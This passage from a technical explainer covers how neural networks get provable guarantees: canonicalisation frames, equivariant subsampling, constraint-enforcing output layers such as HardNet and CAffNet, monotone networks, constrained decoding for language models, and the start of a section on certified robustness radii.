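Sometimes there are several equally good standard poses. Puny and colleagues therefore average over a small set of transformations, called a frame, that depends on the input. The frame $\mathcal{F}(x)$ must follow the input, in the sense that $\mathcal{F}(hx) = h\mathcal{F}(x)$. Every $g$ in the frame of $hx$ then equals $hk$ for some $k$ in the frame of $x$, and

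$$f(g^{-1}hx) = f(k^{-1}h^{-1}hx) = f(k^{-1}x),$$

so the average has the same terms as before. For a cloud of points in space, they centre the cloud, find the three perpendicular directions that describe how it spreads out, and line these up with the coordinate axes. Each direction can point either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 poses. Eight runs thus give exact invariance to infinitely many rotations and reflections. The method isn't defined when the spread is equal in two directions, as it is for the corners of a cube, but such clouds are rare.

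The output can also jump, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a system rotates every photo until its brightest quarter is at the top left. If two neighbouring quarters of a cat photo are almost equally bright, a change too small to see can change which one is brightest. The network then receives the photo rotated by 90 degrees, and its score might drop from 0.9 to 0.1. The score is still the same for all four rotations of either photo, but two photos that look identical get different labels.

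A cleverer rule can't avoid this. Suppose a photo gradually changes into a copy of itself rotated by a quarter turn, without ever looking the same upside down along the way. The rule must bring the first and last pictures to the same standard pose, so it must apply a different turn to each. It has only four turns to choose from, so it must switch abruptly somewhere in between. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved a general version of this for finite groups in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. For quarter turns of photos, their result implies that a frame can guarantee a continuous result for every continuous network only if it contains all four turns, which means using the full average again.

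They also proved that no continuous canonicalisation exists for reordering two or more points in the plane or in space, or for rotating a cloud with at least as many points as dimensions. For reordering, the only frame that avoids jumps is again the whole group of $n!$ orderings. They found such jumps in a trained system for point clouds.

They repair this by giving the poses unequal weights that shrink to zero as a pose becomes ambiguous. For a cloud of points in the plane, the system runs the network once for each point, after rotating the cloud so that the point lies on the positive horizontal axis. A point close to the centre has an unreliable direction, so its result gets a weight of zero. The weighted average is invariant and has no jumps. For invariance to the order of 100 distinct points in the plane, fewer than 200 weighted orders are enough.

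Dym and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, each turned into 100 points in random order. A plain network classified 25.5% correctly, and sorting the points from left to right raised this to 85.6%. The better of two weighted methods reached 88.7%. It used an average over 25 random samples instead of the complete weighted set to reduce computing time, so it was only approximately invariant in this test. With a single sample, its accuracy was 74.2%, well below simple sorting.

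### Where the symmetry stops being exact

The proof for convolutions assumes an infinite grid and a filter applied at every position. Real networks usually skip positions between layers, which is why a shift of one pixel can change the labels they predict. Cohen and Welling state that, in general, a layer that skips positions is equivariant only to the smaller group that maps the remaining positions to each other. If a layer keeps every second position, that group contains only shifts by an even number of pixels.

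Blurring the responses before skipping, which engineers call anti-aliasing, reduces the effect. Suppose the ear filter of the previous section responds with a single 1 among zeros. Without blurring, the largest value that reaches the next layer is either 1 or 0. A blur that replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour makes the largest value either 0.5 or 0.25. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.25 but doesn't disappear, so blurring alone doesn't provide an exact guarantee.

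In *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021), Xu, Kim and colleagues introduce skipping layers that are fully equivariant to shifts, and extend them to other groups. One way to achieve this is to choose which positions to keep based on the picture, for example by always keeping the set that contains the largest response, so that the choice moves with the picture. But this is another form of canonicalisation, so the output can jump when two responses are nearly tied.

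Skipping can also break the symmetry under quarter turns. Take a grid of 5 × 5 values and a layer that looks at blocks of 2 × 2, moving two steps at a time from the top left. It never reaches the last row or column. After a quarter turn, a different part of the picture ends up there. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, proved that the symmetry is exact if every layer satisfies

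$$(i - k) \bmod s = 0,$$

where $i$ is the width of the layer's input, $k$ the width of the filter or block, and $s$ the step. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network, supposedly invariant to quarter turns, to tell a picture from its own quarter turn. With pictures of 32 × 32 pixels it did so perfectly. With 33 × 33 pixels it could not do so at all.

The repair is therefore to change the size of the input. Edixhoven and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, without showing the networks any turned photos in training:

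| Network | Accuracy on upright photos | Average accuracy over the four quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.00% | 48.10% |
| Built-in turns, broken by skipping | 72.48% | 60.01% |
| Built-in turns, exact | 72.55% | 72.55% |

The two figures in the last row are equal, as the proof implies. The exact network still mislabels more than a quarter of the photos, and it makes the same mistakes at all four rotations.

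Exact symmetry can reduce accuracy when all the photos are upright. On CIFAR-10, the network with exact symmetry scored 93.41%, compared with 94.80% for the one with broken symmetry. The networks with broken symmetry learned to use the leftover differences between orientations. They did so even on tissue images, where orientation should carry no information, and Edixhoven and colleagues don't know why.

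Turns by other angles are harder because the pixels no longer land on the grid. The computer has to estimate the new values from neighbouring pixels, which blurs the picture slightly, so turning it by 10 degrees and back does not restore the original exactly. Turning also moves parts of the corners out of the frame, as shifting does at the borders, and those pixels can't be recovered. So small turns and shifts of real photos don't exactly form a group. Edixhoven and colleagues had to black out everything outside a central circle to keep the corners from distorting their measurements. A different grid allows a few more exact turns. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) uses hexagonal patches to handle turns by 60 degrees.

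Even quarter turns of a square photo can cause small rounding differences in the network's output, because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order. In *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2018), the remaining variation between orientations was too small to show on the graphs.

### Choosing the wrong group

A built-in symmetry helps only if the correct labels have it too. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network that is invariant to half turns must give both the same label. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that information about orientation is also lost during training. If the loss function is itself invariant, an equivariant network takes the same training steps whether the examples are all upright or turned at random, so it can't learn from the fact that most photos are upright.

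In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested the effect of building the wrong symmetry group into a network. The task was to classify points on a ring divided into alternating sectors, so the true symmetry was known. One network averaged its output over the correct rotations. Another averaged over the same number of rotations by the wrong angle, and it did worse than a network with no built-in symmetry. This was the study's clearest result, though the task is tiny and Adly describes the study as exploratory.

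### Why no such layer exists for cats

The method works for quarter turns, but it doesn't extend to every change after which a photo still shows a cat, such as a new pose, another breed, different lighting or a cushion in front of the tail. If these changes formed a known group acting on pixels, we could average over it, and every photo that the changes can reach from one cat photo would get the same score. They fail these requirements in several ways.

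Many of these changes are not functions of the pixels. When a sleeping cat stands up, the new photo shows legs and a belly that the old one did not. Two cats can look the same curled up and different standing, so no formula can compute the standing photo from the curled-up one. Changing the breed has a further problem. A group has to act on every possible input, including a photo of a teapot, for which "make it Siamese" has no clear meaning.

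Changes in lighting come closer to being a symmetry. Multiplying all the pixel values by a positive number can be undone by dividing by it, but pixel values stop at 1. Once a bright patch of fur has reached that maximum, darkening the photo doesn't restore the lost detail. Moving the lamp fits less well because the shadows depend on the shape of the cat and the room.

Covering things up has no inverse either, and building it in would be disastrous. Let $c$ be the operation of drawing a closed curtain across the whole picture. A cat photo $x$ and a dog photo $x'$ then become the same picture, and an invariant network would have

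$$f(x) = f(cx) = f(cx') = f(x').$$

Allowing only small changes doesn't help, because a group that contains them must also contain all their combinations. Changing one pixel never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but a long enough series of one-pixel changes turns any picture into any other. A network that is invariant to all one-pixel changes must therefore give every picture the same score.

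A suitable group exists formally, but to write it down we would have to know which pictures are cat photos, and we would then already have a perfect classifier. The group consists of every one-to-one rearrangement of the set of all possible pictures that sends cat photos to cat photos and all other pictures to other pictures. These rearrangements form a group because they can be combined and undone. A network that is invariant under this group gives all cat photos one score and all other pictures another.

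The usable groups cover very little by comparison. A network with quarter turns and mirror images built in is guaranteed to give each photo the same label as at most seven others. If people had checked that the network labels a million cat photos correctly, the guarantee would extend those correct labels to at most eight million pictures in total. It would not cover a new photo of one of those cats taken a second later.

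### Building symmetry in or learning it

Designers can also leave the architecture unchanged and train the network on transformed copies of the examples, which is called data augmentation. Some prominent systems have moved toward this approach. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules and dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2. The argument for the change is that large networks can learn symmetries from enough data, while the layers that build them in are often slow and complicated.

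Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied how well this works for transformers, networks that compare all the pieces of their input with each other. They trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional objects given as clouds of points. A modest number of transformed copies was enough for the networks to learn approximate invariance to rotation, shifting or scaling. The learned invariance extended to larger shifts and scalings than any in the training data. Invariance to changes that distort angles, such as stretching and shearing, was much harder to learn.

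They could partly explain the mechanism for rotations. A transformer compares two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ through a score proportional to $x_i^{\mathsf T} B x_j$, where $B$ is a matrix of weights. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the inner product, which depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so rotating the whole cloud doesn't affect it. After training with 16 rotated copies of each object, the comparisons inside the network barely changed when a new object was rotated, but training doesn't prove a limit on how much they might change for another object.

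Other recent work finds the same limit. In the experiments of *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), augmentation over the whole group closed the gap in task performance but never made the symmetry exact. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) finds that, in a simple linear model with randomly chosen rotations, the symmetry error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of their number, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many. A carefully chosen set of rotations, however, can make this model exactly invariant.

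The evidence on whether built-in symmetry improves accuracy differs by field. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers with and without built-in symmetry to predict how rigid objects interact. Built-in symmetry helped when data were scarce, but data augmentation closed that gap with enough passes through the data. For any given amount of computing, the equivariant networks still did better.

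Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can even grow. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule, which is invariant to rotation, and the forces on its atoms, which turn with the molecule. The error fell with the amount of computing $C$ approximately as

$$L(C) = F\,C^{-\gamma},$$

and $\gamma$ was larger for the networks with more elaborate built-in symmetry. To see why this matters, take invented values of 0.2 and 0.3 for $\gamma$. A thousandfold increase in computing then divides the error by about 4 in the first case and by about 8 in the second. An extra penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't give an ordinary network the same benefit. These results come from up to 34 million training examples and models that fit on a single graphics processor, so they don't settle what happens in much larger systems.

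For ordinary photos, the main gain so far is in speed. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built symmetry under quarter turns and mirror reflections into image transformers. The symmetry forces many weights to be zero or equal, so a basic step that normally takes 64 multiplications needs 12. Their largest models, both a fully equivariant version and one that drops the symmetry in its later layers, matched the accuracy of standard models on ImageNet with 40% less arithmetic. Ông and Bökman also report better accuracy for the same number of weights, but call their results preliminary.

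A trained network without built-in symmetry can be made exactly invariant by averaging its outputs over the group whenever it runs. In Adly's experiment, a network that averaged over the correct rotations in both training and testing matched the recorded accuracies of the network with built-in symmetry to the last bit. Without averaging at test time, the same network failed to reach the target accuracy. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a smaller benefit for molecules, where averaging at test time reduced the error only by a constant factor and soon stopped helping. But the proof of invariance doesn't depend on how much the accuracy improves. For example, averaging an existing cat classifier's scores over the four quarter turns of an image makes the result exactly invariant to those turns, up to rounding, and takes four times the computation.

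## Constraints on outputs enforced by design

A built-in symmetry relates the outputs for different inputs. Designers can also restrict each output separately, for instance by using a sigmoid to keep a score between zero and one. Many applications need more specific restrictions. For example, sales forecasts for a company's shops should add up to the forecast for the whole company, and a controller shouldn't steer a robot into a wall.

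The easiest approach is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever an output breaks the rule. This guarantees nothing, because the penalty acts only on the training examples. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 to learn a curve that had to stay out of forbidden regions, and tested them between −2 and 2. An ordinary network's outputs went into the forbidden regions by up to 3.16, averaged over five runs, compared with 3.70 for a network trained with a penalty. A third network, with a final layer that corrects every output, produced no outputs in the forbidden regions.

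### Moving the output to an allowed point

Let $C(x)$ be the set of allowed outputs for the input $x$, and let $y_{\text{raw}}$ be the output of an ordinary network. A projection layer replaces the raw output with the nearest allowed one:

$$y = \underset{z \in C(x)}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \|z - y_{\text{raw}}\|.$$

Here $y$ is the point $z$ in $C(x)$ closest to $y_{\text{raw}}$. This point lies in $C(x)$ by definition, so the constraint holds for every setting of the weights and every input for which $C(x)$ isn't empty. The method works best when $C(x)$ is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the set is also closed, there is exactly one nearest point.

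Suppose a network puts out two numbers that must satisfy $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$, and its raw output is (0.9, 0.5). The sum is 1.4, which is 0.4 too much. The shortest way back is to take the same amount off both numbers, which gives (0.7, 0.3). For any single constraint of the form $a \cdot y \le b$, the formula is

$$y = y_{\text{raw}} - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot y_{\text{raw}} - b).$$

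Here $a = (1, 1)$, $\|a\|^2 = 2$ and the ReLU gives 0.4, so the layer subtracts 0.2 from each number. If the raw output satisfies the constraint, the ReLU gives 0 and nothing changes. Taking the dot product of both sides of the formula with $a$ gives $a \cdot y = \min(a \cdot y_{\text{raw}},\, b)$, which is never more than $b$, so the constraint always holds.

For example, a cat classifier might return one score for "cat" and another for "Siamese". Every Siamese is a cat, so the "Siamese" score should never exceed the "cat" score. If the raw scores are 0.5 for "cat" and 0.7 for "Siamese", the layer changes both to 0.6. No photo can then get the label "Siamese" without also getting the label "cat". Both labels can still be wrong, for example on a photo of a teapot.

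Equalities work in the same way. Suppose the raw forecasts are 60 and 30 for two shops and 100 for their total. The nearest consistent forecasts are about 63.3, 33.3 and 96.7. If the forecast for the total is much more reliable than the others, it is better to leave it at 100 and raise the shops to 65 and 35. In *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025) allow for this by weighting the distances. Their network predicts a probability distribution, and the layer projects it so that every sample obeys the constraint. They have an exact formula for the new mean and spread under linear equalities, but their formula for the spread is only approximate when the constraints are nonlinear.

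Designers usually keep the layer in place during training, so that the network learns to produce good outputs after the correction. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, tested adding the projection only after training, using a network that drives a simulated robot around obstacles. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

### Several constraints at once

With more than one constraint, there is generally no simple formula for the nearest allowed point. HardNet has a formula for a different allowed point. It deals with affine constraints, which set limits on weighted sums of the outputs. The weights in these sums and the limits may depend on the input. If the rows of a matrix $A$ contain the weights, and the lower and upper limits are $b^l$ and $b^u$, the output is

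$$y = y_{\text{raw}} + A^{+}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - A y_{\text{raw}}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A y_{\text{raw}} - b^u)\big],$$

where $A^+$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists when $A$ isn't square. The formula moves every sum that is out of range exactly to its limit and leaves the other sums unchanged.

If we add the constraint $y_1 \le 0.8$ to the earlier example, the raw output (0.9, 0.5) breaks both constraints. HardNet then moves it to (0.8, 0.2), where both constraints are exactly at their limits. The nearest allowed point is still (0.7, 0.3), so HardNet moves the output slightly further than necessary.

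HardNet's guarantee requires the rows of $A$ to be linearly independent, so $A$ can't have more rows than the network has outputs. If we add a third constraint, $y_2 \le 0.4$, the formula gives approximately (0.73, 0.33). These outputs sum to about 1.07, which breaks the first constraint.

CAffNet removes this condition by trying combinations. It picks some of the constraints, treats them as equalities, and finds the nearest point that satisfies them. It does this for every combination of up to as many constraints as there are outputs, throws away the points that break any of the other constraints, and keeps the closest one that remains. In the example there are six combinations:

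| Constraints treated as equalities | Point | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1 + y_2 = 1$ | (0.7, 0.3) | yes |
| $y_1 = 0.8$ | (0.8, 0.5) | no |
| $y_2 = 0.4$ | (0.9, 0.4) | no |
| $y_1 + y_2 = 1$ and $y_1 = 0.8$ | (0.8, 0.2) | yes |
| $y_1 + y_2 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0.4$ | (0.6, 0.4) | yes |
| $y_1 = 0.8$ and $y_2 = 0.4$ | (0.8, 0.4) | no |

The closest allowed point is (0.7, 0.3). The full system also has a learned term that can slide each point along the boundary. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains, provided that the constraints don't contradict each other. The drawback is that the number of combinations can reach $2^m - 1$ for $m$ constraints. In one test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities, CAffNet met every constraint but took about 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, whereas HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds but broke nearly all the equalities.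 Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose more constraints than HardNet's guarantee covers, so this test doesn't contradict Min and Azizan's proof. A version of CAffNet that tries fewer combinations took about 45% less time.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) finds the true nearest point to within a small error. Its method, operator splitting, works for convex sets in general, including ones with curved boundaries. The method describes the allowed set as the overlap of two simpler sets that are each easy to project onto. For $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$, it can introduce a third number $s$. One set then requires $s = y_1 + y_2$ and the other requires $s \le 1$. The method projects onto the two sets in turn, with a correction after each round that steers the result toward the point nearest to the raw output. The result approaches the exact answer but may not reach it in a finite number of rounds.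 The last step always lands in the set that enforces the equalities, so these hold exactly, but an inequality may be violated by a small amount.

Nonlinear constraints are harder, because the allowed set may not be convex. The area outside an obstacle is an example, since a straight line between two allowed positions can pass through the obstacle. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, approximate each constraint by a linear one near the current output, take a HardNet-like step, and repeat:

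$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T} + \varepsilon I)^{-1}\, r(y_k).$$

Here $r$ lists the current violations, $J$ contains the slopes of the constraints, and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number that shortens the steps. For example, the constraint $y_1^2 + y_2^2 \le 1$ keeps the output within a circle of radius 1. (This set is convex and easy to project onto exactly, but it is used here because the arithmetic is simple.) With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a raw output of (1.2, 0.9), the distance from the centre falls from 1.5 to about 1.097 after one step, 1.010 after two and 1.0007 after three. The output approaches the circle but always stays slightly outside it.

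Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, so it eventually falls below any tolerance. The proof assumes that the constraints aren't too steep, that the total violation varies smoothly, and that its slope never becomes too small while a violation remains, because the steps could then stall. It also assumes that $\varepsilon$ is large enough. These conditions may be hard to check for a complicated set of constraints. In the researchers' own test, a network planned ten steps for a simulated vehicle, with 50 output numbers and 80 constraints. After 500 iterations, the worst violation in 100 trials was 0.058, in the equations for the vehicle's motion. A network trained with penalties had a worst violation of 0.209.

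The table below compares the four systems. They solved different problems on different machines, so the figures in the last two columns allow only a rough comparison.

| System | Constraints | What the proof covers | Largest violation in its own tests | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | affine, independent | exact | 0 | 7 ms, against 1,182 ms for a conventional solver |
| CAffNet | affine, any number | exact | 0 | 1.3 s, against 25.7 s for a solver |
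| Πnet | convex | equalities exact, inequalities in the limit | below 0.001 | 6 ms, against 10 s for a solver on a large problem |
| HardNet++ | nonlinear | any tolerance, under conditions | 0.058 | 500 iterations per output |

"Exact" here means exact apart from rounding. The solvers in the table are general-purpose programs that search for the best allowed answer to each problem from scratch. Networks are especially fast when solving many problems at once. Πnet handled a batch of 1,024 large problems in 0.28 seconds, compared with almost three hours for the solver. For a single small convex problem, however, Πnet took 5 to 6 milliseconds, while a conventional solver took 2.

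### Whether the layer limits what a network can learn

A layer that always outputs (0, 0) would also satisfy $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore want to prove that a constraint layer rules out only functions that break the constraint.

For nearest-point projection onto a convex set, this follows from a basic fact of geometry. The projection never increases the distance to any point in the set. If $t(x)$ is the correct output and it obeys the constraint, then

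$$\|y - t(x)\| \le \|y_{\text{raw}} - t(x)\|.$$

So if an ordinary network can approximate $t$ to within 0.01 everywhere, the same network with the layer is at least as accurate.

HardNet can increase the error because it doesn't always move the raw output to the nearest allowed point. In the example with two constraints, suppose the correct answer is (0.3, 0.7). The raw output (0.9, 0.5) is 0.63 away from it, HardNet's output (0.8, 0.2) is 0.71 away, and the allowed point nearest the raw output, (0.7, 0.3), is 0.57 away. But Min and Azizan show that the error can grow only by a limited factor when the inputs come from a compact set and the matrix $A$ varies continuously with the input. A network that is accurate enough before the correction therefore stays accurate afterward. This gives a universal approximation theorem for continuous functions that obey the constraints. Zhao and colleagues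 prove a similar theorem for CAffNet.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also imply that the flexibility argument still applies, so the layer guarantees only the constraint.

### Monotone networks

Some constraints concern the shape of the function rather than individual outputs. One is monotonicity, as in the earlier example of house prices. Formally, a function is monotone if

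$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x'),$$

where $x \le x'$ means that no number in the first list is greater than the corresponding number in the second. No projection of a single output can enforce this, because the property compares outputs for different inputs.

A simple restriction on the weights is enough. If all the weights that multiply inputs are zero or positive, and the activation function never decreases, then the network is monotone. The proof goes through one layer at a time:

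$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; Wx + b \le Wx' + b \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(Wx + b) \le \sigma(Wx' + b).$$

The outputs of each layer are therefore in the right order when they enter the next. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses this proof and obtains the weights by squaring unrestricted numbers. Gradient descent can then change those numbers freely, and the network stays monotone at every step. If an output should fall as an input rises, the designer reverses the sign of that input. Inputs whose effect has no known direction can go through an ordinary network first.

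The restriction excludes every function that isn't monotone, as intended. Wang, Powell and colleagues, in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, use the example of "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Switching on the first input raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching on the second as well returns it to 0, so no network with only non-negative weights can represent this function.

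But with ReLU activations, the restriction also excludes many monotone functions. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that such a network can only produce convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It can't learn a price that rises and then levels off. Suppose the correct values are 0, 1 and 1 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2, so a network that is correct at 0 and 2 outputs at most 0.5 at 1. Whatever its weights, the network is wrong by at least 0.25 at one of the three inputs.

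The traditional remedy is to use an activation that flattens out at both ends, such as the sigmoid. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) studies the extreme case of an activation that jumps from 0 to 1. Two layers aren't enough to approximate every monotone function, but Sartor and colleagues report that four are. Flat activations slow training because small changes to the weights often have almost no effect. The output also has a fixed maximum, so the network can't continue a rising trend beyond the training data.

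Sartor and colleagues instead alternate the ReLU with its mirror image, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = \min(0, z)$, which rises and then stays flat. A single unit of this kind solves the example:

$$f(x) = 1 + \min(0,\, x - 1)$$

gives 0, 1 and 1. They prove that four layers with alternating activations can approximate any monotone function. The same is true of four layers of ordinary ReLUs if all the weights are zero or negative. Each layer then reverses the order, and an even number of reversals restores it. Their practical version allows weights of both signs and chooses the activation to match each sign:

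$$f(x) = W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. In the second term, a negative weight multiplies a quantity that falls as $x$ rises, so the product rises.

Another way to build a monotone network is to take the minimum of several maximums of increasing linear functions. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes a construction in which the network computes a positive slope, which is then integrated. A designer can also train an ordinary network and check afterwards whether it is monotone, or limit how steep the function is rather than its direction, for example with 1-Lipschitz layers.

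Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, build monotonicity into networks that learn a separate curve for each connection. They also calculate what monotonicity costs when a network turns its input into a list of features. A smooth feature that rises and falls is the sum of an increasing and a decreasing part. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example,

$$x^2 = (x^2 + 2x) - 2x,$$

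and both $x^2 + 2x$ and $2x$ are increasing. A monotone network can therefore put out these two features, and a later step can subtract one from the other. Krasnov and colleagues use this idea to prove that a monotone network needs at most twice as many features to sort a dataset into the same groups.

On real data, the choice of construction makes little difference to accuracy in some tasks and more in others. In Sartor and colleagues' comparison, a simple network with non-negative weights and sigmoids predicted loan defaults with 65.2% accuracy, and their own design reached 65.4%. For heart disease, the figures were 89% and 94%. A bank using either loan network can be certain that a larger debt never lowers the predicted risk, but about a third of the predictions are wrong.

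Monotonicity can also greatly reduce the computation needed for other proofs. If each input lies between a lower and an upper limit, a monotone function takes its highest value when every input is at its upper limit, so checking this single point is enough to bound the function over the whole range. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this to prove that systems such as road networks never reach an unsafe state. They train a monotone network whose output is low for starting states and high for unsafe ones, then check that no step of the system can carry the output across a threshold between the two. They certified a system of oscillators described by 13,659 numbers. The proof assumes that the system itself is monotone and that increasing any of its numbers never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. If the system isn't monotone,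 checking only the points where inputs are at their limits isn't enough.

Monotonicity helps little in recognising cats from raw pixels. A brighter pixel is evidence for a white cat and against a black one, so neither brightening nor darkening a pixel should always raise the cat score.

### Constrained decoding in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, and the computer uses the probabilities to pick a token. Many programs need the result in a fixed format, such as JSON, a common notation for data, and a single missing bracket can make the whole text unreadable to them.

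Constrained decoding rules out such errors. Before each choice, the computer works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text under the rules of a grammar. It sets the raw number of every other token to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of zero. If $s$ is the text so far and $V(s)$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probabilities are

$$q(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in V(s)} p(u \mid s)} \quad \text{for } t \in V(s),$$

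and zero for all other tokens. After every step, the text is the beginning of at least one valid text. The computer allows the model to stop only when the text is complete. A finished output is therefore valid whatever the weights are.

Suppose a model that can read images has to describe a photo as either `{"animal": "cat"}` or `{"animal": "dog"}`. Given a photo of a teapot, it will still name one of the two animals. The designer can add a third option, "none", but this doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it for the teapot.

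The guarantee applies only to finished text. Most systems limit the number of tokens, and a text that reaches the limit may end in the middle, for example at `{"animal": "ca`, which is a valid beginning but not valid JSON. The risk is greatest when the grammar allows text of any length inside the quotation marks, because the model may never close them. A designer can prevent this by limiting the length of every field so that the longest valid text fits. Alternatively, the decoder can track the shortest valid ending and allow only tokens that leave enough room for it.

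Masking can also change which valid answer is most likely. Suppose the only valid answers are "grey cat" and "black dog". The model starts with "grey" 80% of the time and "black" 20% of the time. After "grey" it continues with "kettle" 90% of the time and "cat" 10%, and after "black" it always continues with "dog". Without a mask, it writes "grey cat" 8% of the time and "black dog" 20%, so "grey cat" makes up about 29% of its valid answers. With the mask, "grey cat" appears 80% of the time, because the mask removes "kettle" only after the model has written "grey", which leaves "cat" as the only possible continuation.

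We can avoid the distortion by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid texts until a valid one appears. In the example this takes between three and four attempts on average, but if valid texts are rare it can take millions. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) proposes a compromise that records which beginnings led to dead ends and lowers their probability in later samples. The probabilities approach the correct ones as the number of samples grows.

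Studies differ on whether constrained decoding harms or improves answer quality. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, argue that a strict grammar harms reasoning if it allows only the final answer, because the model cannot write out intermediate steps. Their method lets the model reason in free text and applies the grammar only to the parts that need it. This improved accuracy on mathematics and logic problems by up to 10 percentage points over both fully constrained and unconstrained decoding. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to about 4% on simple reasoning tasks, using a format with a field for reasoning before the answer. The results are compatible if the harm comes mainly from leaving no room to reason rather than from required syntax such as brackets and quotation marks.

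Geng and colleagues also tested different tools on about 10,000 format descriptions from real applications. The best tool supported roughly twice as many as the worst. A guarantee of valid output covers only the rules that the tool enforces, so users need to check whether it silently ignores any.

### What the designer has to write down

All these methods require the designer to express the constraint as a formula or grammar, using only quantities available when the network runs. A projection layer can keep a robot's commands within safe limits if it is given the obstacles' positions. If a sensor misses an obstacle, the layer still enforces its constraint, but the constraint is wrong. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't ensure that the list of constraints is complete or that the model of the robot is accurate.

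For the cat classifier, we could try to define the allowed scores as

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} [0.5,\, 1] & \text{if } x \text{ shows a cat,} \\ [0,\, 0.49] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Projecting an output onto either interval is easy, but choosing the right interval for every photo requires a perfect cat classifier, just as writing down the symmetry group for cats did.

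## Certified radius around a single input

Nobody can write down the correct score for every possible photo, but a proof can start from one photo that a person has recognised as a cat and cover the pictures close to it. A classifier $f$, which returns a label, is robust at an input $x$ with radius $\epsilon$ if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

A certified radius around a picture is a distance $\epsilon$ for which someone has proved that the network gives the same label to every picture within $\epsilon$ of it. The nearest picture with a different label may be further away, so the certified radius is a lower bound on that distance. Distances in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

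Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a new defence looks effective and then fails against a stronger or better-tuned attack. A certificate covers every change within the radius, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

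### Stable labels and correct labels

A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a classifier labels a photo of a teapot "cat" with a certified radius of 1, it also mislabels every picture of the teapot within that distance. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the classifier runs, and that no current method is close to doing this.

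Researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a fixed radius. This figure can mislead on its own. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. If half the test photos show cats, a classifier that labels everything "cat" has a certified robust accuracy of 50% at every radius, so we should always look at ordinary accuracy too.

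A low certified accuracy may be due to a weak proof rather than a fragile classifier. The same paper compares two ways of certifying small image transformers that add random noise to their inputs. Their ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly equal, at 81.57% and 81.14%, but at a radius of 0.05 the first had a certified accuracy of 75.75% and the second only 51.65%, largely because the first method has a tighter proof.

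### A radius from the steepness of the network

The quickest certificates use a limit on how fast the scores can change. Let $F(x)$ be the list of raw scores, one for each class. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $F$ is the smallest number for which

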